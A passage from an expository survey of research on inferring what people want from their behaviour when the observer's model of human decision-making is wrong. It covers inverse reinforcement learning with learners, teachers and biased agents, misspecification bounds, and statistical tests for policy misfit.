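
V(s, π_C) is how well a plan based on those objects would work in reality, |C| is the number of objects to keep in mind, and H is a bias towards or against noticing certain things. In one example, a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drives over one icy patch but avoids another. A driver with a strong bias drives over both and risks sliding into parked cars.

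Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 such drivers and tried to recover each one's biases from 125 drives. They estimated a bias against noticing traffic cones more accurately than one against noticing parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that the simulated drivers usually planned for parked cars despite their bias, so the bias rarely affected what they did. An observer may therefore learn less about inattention to serious hazards than about inattention to minor ones.

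The method requires a known reward and assumes that the driver keeps the same objects in mind for the whole drive. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, models of rational inattention can estimate both a person's reward function and the effort it takes them to acquire information. These models assume that people weigh this effort sensibly when deciding what to look at.

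### People who are still learning

A newcomer to the town changes their route as they learn more about it. Each change depends on what they have experienced so far, unlike a switch between fixed types.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, include the learning in the likelihood:

P(τ₁, …, τₙ | θ) = Π P(τᵢ | wᵢ), with wᵢ₊₁ = L(wᵢ, τᵢ, θ)

Here τᵢ is the person's i-th trajectory and wᵢ is their estimate of the action values when they begin it. L is a learning rule that updates that estimate using the rewards the person would have received if θ were their reward function. Each candidate reward function now predicts a sequence of changing policies.

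Giles and Chan tested what happens when the observer is wrong about whether the person is learning. Their 5×5 gridworld had a hole to avoid and two reward squares, each worth between 0 and 4 points. This gave 25 possible reward functions, so the true one had a prior probability of 4%. Some simulated people followed a fixed Boltzmann policy, while others learned the action values by trial and error. The observer watched 181 trajectories, and Giles and Chan repeated each test 150 times.

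When the observer treated a learner as someone with a fixed policy, its average posterior for the true reward function was barely above 4%. Treating someone with a fixed policy as a learner was about as bad. The learner's early trajectories were the most misleading, because the learner's policy later approached the one the observer expected. Giles and Chan see this as a good reason to let people practise before their demonstrations are recorded.

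Mistakes about the details of the learning rule usually did less harm. One parameter, λ, sets how much the learner relies on the full results of a trajectory instead of its own running estimates. When the learner's λ was 0.5, an observer that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward function a posterior probability of at least 20%.

A learner can even reveal more than an expert. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so an observer can't learn from their choices which fruit they like. A newcomer who presses the left button and gets an apple will tend to press it again if they like apples, and to try the other one if they don't. In the gridworld, learners were more informative than people with fixed policies when choices were noisy (a β of 2), but less informative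 when β was 10.

The observer can use this information only if it knows roughly how the person learns and can see what happened to them. Giles and Chan used only simulated learners, and they note that their learning rules may not model people well.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the person improves fast enough, without specifying a learning rule. It then proves what an observer can learn from the person's actions alone. The results depend on how "fast enough" is defined.

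One version says that the person is a no-regret learner. If there is only one state, this means that

max Σ [R*(a) − R*(a_t)] ≤ f(T), where f(T) / T → 0

R* is the true reward function, a_t is the person's action at time t, the sum runs over T choices, and the maximum is over fixed actions a. In other words, the average reward the person loses by not always taking the best fixed action shrinks to zero.

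The observer can then find out which action is best by copying the person's previous choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most one point more in total than the person. But it may never learn anything else. A commuter who takes the river route every morning has no regret whether they love the river or like all the routes equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that the average error in the estimated rewards shrinks to zero for every such learner.

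In the other version, the person makes Boltzmann choices based on R̂_t, their current estimate of the rewards, and this estimate approaches the truth:

Σ max |R̂_t(a) − R*(a)| ≤ f(T), where f(T) grows no faster than T^α for some α < 1

The sum is again over T choices, and the maximum is over actions. For this learner, the observer can count how often the person has taken each action and pick the reward function whose Boltzmann policy has the same frequencies.

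Suppose the river route is worth 2 points more than the market route and β is 1. The newcomer chooses at random for ten mornings, then learns the true values and takes the river route with probability 0.88. After 100 mornings, the expected share of river walks is about 0.84, which gives an estimated difference of 1.68 points. After 1,000 mornings, the estimate rises to 1.96 because the ten random mornings make up only 1% of the data.

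Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks to zero in this way as long as no action becomes vanishingly rare. They prove similar results for tasks with several states. The observer has to know β and can recover only the differences between rewards. The method works only if the person makes mistakes, because the observer can't tell how much someone dislikes the market route if they never take it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that the Boltzmann formula is not itself a model of learning or exploration. Their paper contains no experiments, so how well either assumption describes real people is still an open question.

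### People who may or may not be teaching

Someone who knows that a robot is watching may choose actions to teach it something. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that has learned that it may walk on the pavement and now has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person, who just does the task, is equally likely to take either, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

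Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that the grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers this probability to 1/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to 0.

When a literal robot mistakes a pedagogic teacher for a literal person, it becomes less confident than it should be, but its beliefs still move in the right direction. A pedagogic robot that mistakes a literal person for a teacher can become certain of something false, because a literal person takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is allowed.

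Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ the robots that assume each of them, and U a payoff that the person and robot share, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer inequalities hold because each robot responds optimally to the person it assumes. The middle one holds if a person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well with it as a literal person would. This is a mild assumption about people, since the teaching doesn't have to be optimal.

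Milli and Dragan then used recordings of 60 people in gridworlds with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned the points a second person scored after learning from their demonstration, so they had a reason to teach.

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot had done better with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly.

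One reason is that people who are asked to teach don't all do it the way the model assumes. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people in the literal group, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%. That was still higher than the literal robot's, so the real teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways.

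Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts people's actions better can be worse at inferring what they want. They also tried to make the pedagogic robot predict teachers better by giving it a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, but its inferences did not improve.

Here is a version of their example. A person wants tea or coffee, and a robot sees one action. In three recordings the person wanted coffee, and they opened the coffee tin twice and filled the kettle once. In six recordings they wanted tea, and they filled the kettle twice and opened the tea tin four times. Two models agree about people who want coffee but differ about people who want tea:

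| | Fills kettle if they want tea | Opens tea tin if they want tea | Fills kettle if they want coffee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Model 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the recorded frequencies exactly and gives the recordings four times the probability that model 2 does. But each tin identifies the drink under both models, so only the kettle is ambiguous. If the robot starts at even odds and sees someone fill the kettle, it stays at even odds under model 1 but gives tea a probability of 2/3 under model 2. Two of the three people who filled the kettle wanted tea, so model 2 gives a higher joint probability to what the three actually wanted, 4/27 compared with 1/8 under model 1.

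Model 2 gives better inferences because the robot's prior is also wrong. The prior gives tea and coffee even odds, but tea was twice as common as coffee in the recordings, and model 2's mistake about behaviour happens to compensate for this. With a prior of 2/3 for tea, model 1 would give better inferences. Correcting a robot's model of how people act can therefore worsen its conclusions about what they want if another error remains.

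## How far do errors about the policy distort conclusions about what the person wants?

The distortion has no limit unless the observer assumes something about how people turn wants into actions, because any policy is consistent with any reward function. Researchers have worked out which mistakes in that assumption leave the conclusions intact, but they disagree about how much the others distort them.

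### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer that already knows what the person would do in every state, so it can't learn anything by watching for longer. They describe the person as a planner p and a reward function R. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skills, biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) explains the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

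Suppose a commuter takes the 10-minute river route every morning instead of the 12-minute market route. Here are five pairs that explain this:

| Planner | Reward function | What a robot with this reward function would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises total reward | −1 per minute of walking | Suggest short routes |
| Ignores the reward and follows π | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
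| Maximises immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | Keep the person's habits exactly as they are |
| Minimises immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | Make the person do anything else |
| Minimises total reward | +1 per minute of walking | Suggest the longest detour it can find |

All five predict the same walks. This holds in general because, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

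Caution doesn't guarantee that the robot avoids a large loss, either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the reward an agent loses by not acting optimally. Whatever the robot does, the person's policy is compatible with some reward function under which the robot's regret is at least half the largest possible.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

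When explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Given the simplest pair that explains the policy, a few extra lines of code can compute the policy by applying the pair's planner to its reward function. A few more can turn the policy into one of the degenerate pairs in the middle three rows of the table, for example by giving 1 point for whatever the policy does. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

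Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex. It has to specify every bias and its strength, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so the policy alone does not determine these details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable".

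"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that a preference for simplicity can't reliably separate what a person wants from its exact opposite. Changing the sign of the reward function and making the planner minimise instead of maximise takes very little code, and the predicted actions stay the same.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is a single symbol, but they would have to know that pair first.

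### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how far a few assumptions would go. They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough by itself, since someone who always maximises a reward function still looks the same as someone who always minimises its opposite. They therefore add one of two further assumptions:

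- The observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.
- The person is close to optimal.

Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. If the rewards for some tasks are known, the method first trains the network to reproduce the person's behaviour in those tasks. It then freezes the network and, in each remaining task, searches for the reward function that makes the network reproduce what the person did. If no rewards are known, it fits the planner and the rewards together while pulling the planner towards optimal behaviour.

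Shah and colleagues tested reward inference on simulated people with various biases, in grids with good and bad squares. Some gave in to a small reward on the way to a larger one, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some could see only nearby rewards. Training a neural network to model the person's planning sometimes led to better reward inference than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network only approximated planning, and its inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption about the person was better overall.

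They recommend combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases. They used networks from 2019 and expected the method to improve with better ones. But the assumption that people plan the same way across tasks may remain a problem, because people often use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

A person's bias can help an observer infer what they want, if the observer knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person near a hole could try for either of two rewards. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, and the observer can see which one that is.

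### When a wrong model still finds the right reward

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so designers need to know how much misspecification they must remove to make the inferred rewards accurate (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact definition of a harmless error. Let f be the observer's model of how a reward function becomes a policy, and let g be the way the person's reward function really becomes their policy. If the person's true reward function is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and settles on some reward function R_H with f(R_H) = g(R*). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

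- f and g are different.
- The observer would find a reward function equivalent to the true one if f were correct.
- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.

"Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions have the same optimal policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also assumes unlimited data.

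| Observer's model | Finds the right optimal policies if | Finds the right ranking of policies if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann rationality | the person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description is known | only the weight α is wrong |
| Optimality | the model is exactly right | never |

In the maximum-causal-entropy model, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random, and α is the weight of the bonus.

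Suppose a commuter can choose between routes of 10, 12 and 20 minutes, and takes the fastest on 80% of mornings and each of the others on 10%. A Boltzmann observer correctly infers that the 10-minute route is best. But it also infers that the other two are equally good, so if the 10-minute route closes, it may recommend the 20-minute one.

An observer that assumes optimality does worse. Since the commuter sometimes takes each route, it has to conclude that all three are equally good.

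The Boltzmann condition covers many kinds of random error, but not the error of someone who takes a slower route nearly every day out of habit or because they haven't noticed the faster one.

### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

The models in the table are not robust to any error in γ, the discount on later rewards.

Suppose a person can buy a coffee at the market now, worth 1 point to them, or a better one at the office later, worth 1.5. They discount the later coffee by half, so it is worth 0.75 when they decide. With β at 1, they buy the market coffee on 56% of mornings. An observer that knows the market coffee is worth 1, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, infers that the office coffee is worth 0.75/0.9, or about 0.83. If it could bring the person either coffee right away, it would bring the market coffee, although the person would prefer the office one.

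Skalse and Abate's proof uses a change to the reward function called potential shaping. Let Φ give a score to every state, and add

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The person gains a bonus on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole trajectory everything cancels except the score of the starting state, so the change has no effect on what the person does, and the observer can't detect it. With a different γ, the bonuses no longer cancel. Because Φ can be as large as we like, even a tiny error in γ can change which policy is best.

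A similar argument applies to the dynamics. If a ferry runs on half of all days, someone who gets 2 points when it runs and 0 when it doesn't will behave like someone who gets 1 point either way. An observer with the wrong timetable can mistake one for the other, but only the first would gain from a more reliable ferry.

The result covers any model in which these undetectable changes leave behaviour the same, which probably includes most natural ones. There are exceptions if the observer knows more about the reward. For example, if only one transition has a reward, the discount rate γ does not affect which policy is best. Even a tiny difference between optimal policies also counts as a failure in this result. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct γ would usually give a nearly correct answer, but left that case to later work.

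### Policies that are nearly right

The later work was less reassuring. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They replace the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions. To calculate it, they remove the parts of each reward function that cannot affect the ranking of policies, then scale what is left to a standard size. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and it is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

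When a person is almost indifferent between two options, a small error about their policy can reverse the preference an observer infers. Suppose someone's true preferences would lead them to take the river route on 50.1% of mornings, but a slight bias reduces this to 49.9%. A Boltzmann observer infers that they prefer the market route. The two policies are almost identical, but the true and inferred rewards rank the routes in opposite orders, so the distance between these rewards is 1.

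Whether this matters depends on how noisy the person's choices are, because they determine only the product of β and the difference in value, here about 0.004. If β is 1 and the reward is minus one per minute, the observer's mistake makes each walk about a quarter of a second longer. If β is 0.001, so that the choices are much noisier, the same percentages mean that the river route is four minutes better. The noisier the choices, the larger the preference that a small bias can hide.

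Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had earlier reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also began with a negative result. Their observer describes the reward function by parameters θ and picks the values that make the recorded actions most probable.

When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a small error in the model of a person's policy can provably cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model, any record of actions and any ε > 0, there is a policy for the person whose KL divergence from the model is below ε in every state and for every reward function. Each recorded action is the most probable one under this policy and the true reward, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters θ is more than half the largest possible.

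The construction raises the person's probability density in tiny intervals around the recorded actions, and only for the true value of θ. The intervals are so narrow that the policy as a whole hardly changes, but the likelihood changes enormously because it depends only on the density at the recorded actions.

In one version, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. They like low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. Suppose θ is near 0, but people with a θ this low overrate an interval close to 1, a trillionth wide, by a factor of a billion. They pick a number inside it about 6 times in 10,000, and the divergence is only about 0.01 nats. When the observer sees them pick such a number, the observer infers that θ is near 1.

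Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The bias has to be in exactly the right place, and the person hardly ever picks a number in the interval that contains the recorded action.

### When the reward error stays small

Their positive result requires both the person's policy and the observer's model to be strongly log-concave in θ. This means that, for each action, the graph of its log-probability against θ curves downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c > 0. Roughly, if raising θ has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again. Then

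E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

Here θ̂ is the inferred value, θ* is the true one, and D is the KL divergence between the person's policy and the model under the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits.

Suppose the river route is better than the market route by θ points, and the true value of θ is 1. A Boltzmann model with β at 1 predicts that the person takes the river route on 73% of mornings, but the person slightly overrates that route and takes it on 78%. The divergence between the actual and predicted policies is 0.0064. With two options, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the river route. If p stays between 0.1 and 0.9, c is 0.09 and the bound on the squared error in θ is 0.14. The actual error is 0.27 points, or 0.07 when squared.

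If the observer must also consider values of θ that make one route 99.9% likely, c falls to about 0.001 and the bound rises to about 13, which is too large to be useful here. The guarantee is therefore strongest for people whose choices stay fairly mixed.

Ordinary behaviour can also violate the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a 3×3 grid in which going up is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6.

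They also bound D for people who misjudge the dynamics or care too little about the future. In both cases D grows at most in proportion to the size of the bias, but the constants are huge. With the values from their gridworlds (five actions, rewards up to 4 and a discount rate of 0.98), the factor for misjudged dynamics is 100,000. We can conclude little about any actual person from a bound this loose, so their case rests mainly on the experiments.

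In the gridworlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby square worth 1 point or continue past lava to a goal worth 3. The observer had to infer the goal's value. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others cared too little about the future. In all three grids, when the person's policy diverged only slightly from the observer's model, the error in the inferred value was also small. Hong and colleagues found the same in *Lunar Lander*, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. The simulated players either misjudged the strength of the thrusters or had not finished learning the game.

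For a test with human data, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing *Lunar Lander* and trained a behaviour-cloning model on their combined recordings. The players tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers treated the clone as the true human policy and gave the observer a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with increasing shares of the clone. The inferred position became more accurate as the clone's share increased.

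This is an easy test because the reward has only one unknown number and each model moves directly from the previous one towards the truth. Real improvements to a model can be less direct. Milli and Dragan's teaching experiments, for instance, showed that a model can be better at predicting people's behaviour but worse at inferring what they want.

Skalse and Abate (2024) object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real data rarely provide. They also object to measuring the error by the ordinary distance between reward functions, since two reward functions can be very close on that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. Both objections matter much more when the observer is trying to learn what someone wants in general than when the designer has already reduced the reward to one or two meaningful numbers, such as the position of a landing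 pad.

### A misjudged level of randomness

An error in β, which sets how random the person's choices are, is one of the few that do limited harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that chooses the conditions in which a person demonstrates a task, such as the friction of an object, so that the inferred reward will also work in other conditions. Its main results assume that the observer knows β, but it also covers the case where the observer doesn't.

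If the person's true coefficient is β* and the observer assumes β, the observer infers the true reward function multiplied by β*/β. The ranking of policies by reward stays the same, as Skalse and Abate also found. But Villin and colleagues score policies by reward plus a bonus for randomness, so the wrong scale upsets the balance between the two. The extra loss is at most proportional to

(β*/β − 1)²

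For someone with β = 1 who thinks the river route is 2 points better, the limit is about 0.004 points per walk if the observer's β is off by 10%, and 0.017 if it is off by 20%. More demonstrations don't remove this loss.

The result also covers people who are slightly mistaken about the aim of the task. In general, once the observer has enough data, the inferred reward works about as well as the person's own behaviour. But this requires the person to act as if following one reward function, close to the true one, in all the conditions the observer can choose. A habit that works well in one setting and badly in another may not fit any such function.

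### A model broad enough to include the person's

An observer may not need to know exactly how a person thinks, as long as its model is broad enough. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) prove a result of this kind for the case where the evidence is people's scores of an AI system's behaviour rather than their own actions.

In their theory, a person cares about features of the behaviour and scores it based on the features they believe are present. In one example, someone scores four pieces of computer code, one of which contains a security flaw they don't notice. The observer can't tell from the scores how the person feels about security flaws, and could infer a reward function that favours such flaws. Adding a piece of code in which the person does notice a flaw removes the ambiguity, even though they still miss the first one.

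Lang and Forré say that one model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and scores that the other allows. A model is complete if the scores determine the true values. They prove that if the observer's model is complete and covers the person's, any reward function in the observer's model that reproduces the scores gives the right values for all behaviour, so the observer doesn't need to find out which narrower model describes the person.

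Both conditions are necessary for this guarantee, but there is a tradeoff between them. A broader model covers more people but leaves at least as much ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer is the extreme case. Its set contains every possible planner, so it covers everybody but leaves every reward function possible. Lang and Forré also assume that the observer knows all the scores exactly. They suggest building broad models from the internal features of large AI models but have not tested this.

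### Why good predictions are not enough

Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the Alignment Forum, argue that trusting a model because it predicts well can be a serious mistake. Designers can check the model's predictions, but they usually can't check the inferred reward function directly, because nobody can observe what a person wants.

Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer that thinks the person enjoys the task predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. One that understands the goal could be right every day, but it does worse than the first observer if small mistakes about how the person works towards the goal make its predictions wrong on just two days.

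An observer using Bayes' rule can make the same choice. Suppose the enjoyment theory gives probability 0.99 to the person's action on each of the 99 boring days and 0.01 to what happens on day 100. The goal theory gives each day's action a probability of 0.9, because it predicts more days off than the person takes. With equal priors, the posterior odds after all 100 days favour the enjoyment theory by about 140 to 1. If a shortcut to the goal then appears, the observer will expect the person to ignore it and may arrange more of the boring work for them.

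Steinhardt and Evans accept that the goal theory might predict better with more detailed data, since people work differently when they are trying to get something finished. But they point out that language models built around grammatical structure had predicted text less well than models that ignored it, so a theory closer to the real mechanism does not always predict better. They suggest giving more weight to the predictions that depend most on what the person wants, such as the one for day 100.

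Even perfect predictions in every situation would not show what a person wants. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. Both the theory that Bob values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and in denial about his health predict this correctly. An assistant that assumed he values smoking might offer him cigarettes.

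## How can an observer tell that none of its policies fits?

An observer can compare how well a policy predicts the person's actions with how well it would predict the actions of someone who really followed it. If the person's actions are much more surprising under the policy than that follower's would be, the policy is probably wrong. The posterior can't show this, because it only ranks the candidate policies against each other.

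The comparison has to be statistical, because a wrong policy usually gives every action some probability, so nothing the person does rules it out. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) illustrates the problem with five actions by another agent. The policy the observer attributes to that agent gives actions 1, 2 and 3 probabilities that change from round to round.

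| Round | Predicted probabilities | Action taken | Its probability | Divided by the highest probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

Only action 1 in round 4 would have refuted the policy outright. The whole record has a probability of about 0.0005 under the policy, but that isn't evidence against it by itself, because any long record is improbable under a policy that leaves much to chance. Even the most probable sequence of five actions has a probability of only 0.05.

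The last column is more useful. It averages 0.47, while someone who followed the policy would average 0.81, and would average 0.47 or less only about 3 times in 1,000. Five actions therefore already give the observer good reason to doubt the policy.

### Testing a policy by simulation

An exact calculation like this is feasible only for short records and simple scores. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's algorithm instead learns from simulation which scores to expect. In its usual setting, it repeats these steps as the record grows:

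1. Draw 51 actions from the policy, given everything that has really happened so far, and add one to each of 51 simulated records. One of these records serves as a reference.
2. Score the real record and the reference, and subtract. Average this difference over the records as they stood after each round.
3. Do the same with each of the other 50 simulated records in place of the real one. The results show which differences are normal if the policy is right.
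4. Fit a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to those 50 results.
5. Divide the curve's height at the real result by its height at the peak. The observer rejects the policy if this ratio, which serves as the p-value, is below 0.01.

A p-value is usually the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis is true. The ratio of heights is easier to compute and more cautious about rejecting a policy. On a normal distribution, the ratio falls to 0.01 about three standard deviations from the peak, and a correct policy would produce a result at least that far out only about 0.24% of the time. But the observer repeats the test as it watches, so a correct policy has many chances to fail.

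The designer has to choose how to score a record. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use three scores, separately and in combination. The first is the average from the table above. The second compares the probability the policy gives to the action taken with the probability it gives to an action drawn from the policy. The third measures how closely the overall frequency of each action matches the policy's average prediction.

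Poorly chosen scores can miss an obvious pattern, such as the commuter's strict alternation between two routes. If the policy gives each route a 50% chance, the first two scores are perfect whatever the commuter does, and the third is perfect because the overall frequencies match. A score for how often the commuter changes route would reveal the pattern.

### How many actions the test needs

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the algorithm on 1,000 simulated interactions, each lasting 10,000 rounds. The other agent followed a random sequence of probabilities over 2, 10 or 20 actions and did not react to anything. The observer's policy was correct in half of the interactions.

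With most combinations of scores, the observer made the right decision in close to 100% of rounds, even with 20 actions. The frequency score alone failed because, over a long record, all these random agents use every action about equally often. Ten simulated records gave an average accuracy of 90%. Using 50 added up to 10 percentage points, and going from 50 to 100 added almost nothing. Each update took less than 10 milliseconds.

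These accuracies don't translate directly into a number of actions. An observer that is right about a wrong policy in 99% of 10,000 rounds could still have been wrong in each of the first 100, which is more than three months of walks to work.

The number of observations needed depends mostly on how wrong the policy is. Suppose a commuter turns left on 60% of mornings, and the app counts left turns to test its policy that predicts 90%. After only 9 mornings, the count is typically three standard deviations below the prediction. If the policy predicts 55%, a gap of three standard deviations typically takes about 890 mornings. The app can therefore reject its worst policies quickly, including the one it gave almost all the probability after 100 mornings, but it may need years to detect a small error.

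The test did less well with agents that react to the observer. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested it in 78 simple games with agents controlled by hand-written rules, decision trees or neural networks. The observer usually kept a correct policy, but it often failed to reject a wrong one.

A decision tree shows why. Each branch gives the agent's response to a particular series of moves by the observer. If the real tree and the observer's version differ only on branches that the observer's moves never reach, the record contains no evidence of the difference. The car that never edged towards the lane line had the same problem.

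Accuracy improved significantly, especially for decision trees, when the observer acted at random and so reached more branches. It stayed relatively low for neural networks, partly because two different networks can have almost identical action probabilities. Confusing two such networks matters little if the observer only wants to predict the agent.

### When random error hides a missing strategy

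Psychologists studying how someone makes decisions also choose an explanation from a list of strategies. In a typical experiment, people judge which of two cities has more inhabitants. They know whether each city is a state capital and whether it has an airport, a university and a major football team. A person might weigh these cues by how reliable they are, count how many favor each city, or go by the most reliable cue on which the cities differ.

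In 2003, Bröder and Schiffer published a widely used method for telling such strategies apart. Each person answers several types of question on which the strategies predict different answers, with many repetitions of each type. The method assumes that a person uses one strategy throughout and makes errors at the same rate on every type. It estimates that rate for each strategy, then picks the strategy that fits best after a penalty for flexibility.

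Moshagen and Hilbig (2011) tested what happens when the right strategy is missing from the candidates in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*. They simulated people who check the cues one at a time, pick the first city to reach three positive cues, and guess if neither city does.

| Strategy | A or B? | C or D? | E or F? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weigh the cues | A | D | E |
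| Count the cues | A | D | guess |
| Use the best cue | A | C | E |
| First to three cues (not on the list) | A | guess | E |

Each simulated person answered every type of question 30 times and made errors on 10% of answers. The method correctly identified the strategy of at least 97.9% of the people who used a listed one. But it also assigned a listed strategy to 85% of the people who used the unlisted one, classifying about half as weighing the cues and half as using the best cue. In over 99% of cases, the evidence favored the best-fitting strategy over the runner-up by at least three to one.

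A rule meant to prevent such mistakes did not help much. Moshagen and Hilbig discarded any strategy that needed an average slip rate of 30% or more. Someone who uses the three-cue strategy picks A and E 90% of the time, and C and D half the time each. If this person is wrongly taken to be weighing the cues, the slip rates come out as 10%, 50% and 10%. They average 23%, so the rule does not discard the weighing strategy.

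The uneven slips give the mistake away. A slip rate of 23% should produce about 7 slips in 30 answers to each type of question, not 3, 15 and 3. The standard measure of the mismatch is

G² = 2 · Σ O · ln(O / E)

where O is how often each answer occurred, E is how often the strategy predicts it, and the sum covers both answers to all three types of question. Here G² is 17.2. Someone who really weighed the cues and slipped at a constant rate would produce a value that high only about 2 times in 10,000.

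Moshagen and Hilbig rejected every strategy that failed this test at the 5% level. This correctly left 95.5% of the three-cue people unclassified, but it also left between 5.7% and 10.3% of the people who did use a listed strategy unclassified.

The test needs enough data to reject a wrong strategy. With only 10 answers to each type of question and the same proportions of slips, there would be 1, 5 and 1 slips, and G² would be 5.7. G² exceeds that value about 6% of the time when the strategy is correct, so the wrong strategy would narrowly pass.

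Real people also make uneven errors. According to Moshagen and Hilbig, people often choose a city whose name they recognise over one they don't in more than 80% of cases. They tend to follow this rule when it gives the right answer and depart from it when it doesn't, so they must be using some other knowledge as well, rather than just following the rule with occasional slips.

A failed test doesn't always mean that the person's strategy is missing from the observer's set. Someone may weigh the cues exactly as in the model but slip more often when the cities are close in size. The assumption of a constant slip rate is then wrong, and the observer may discard a strategy that is basically right. Moshagen and Hilbig acknowledge that a poor fit can come from such secondary assumptions. A good fit isn't proof either, because a different strategy might predict the same answers to every question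 in the experiment.

### Misfit and the rationality coefficient

The slip rate in that simulation rose from 10% to 23% because the right strategy was missing. A robot can use the same effect as a warning. In the Boltzmann model, the rationality coefficient β falls when the person's actions look more random, as they do when the robot doesn't know what the person is trying to do.

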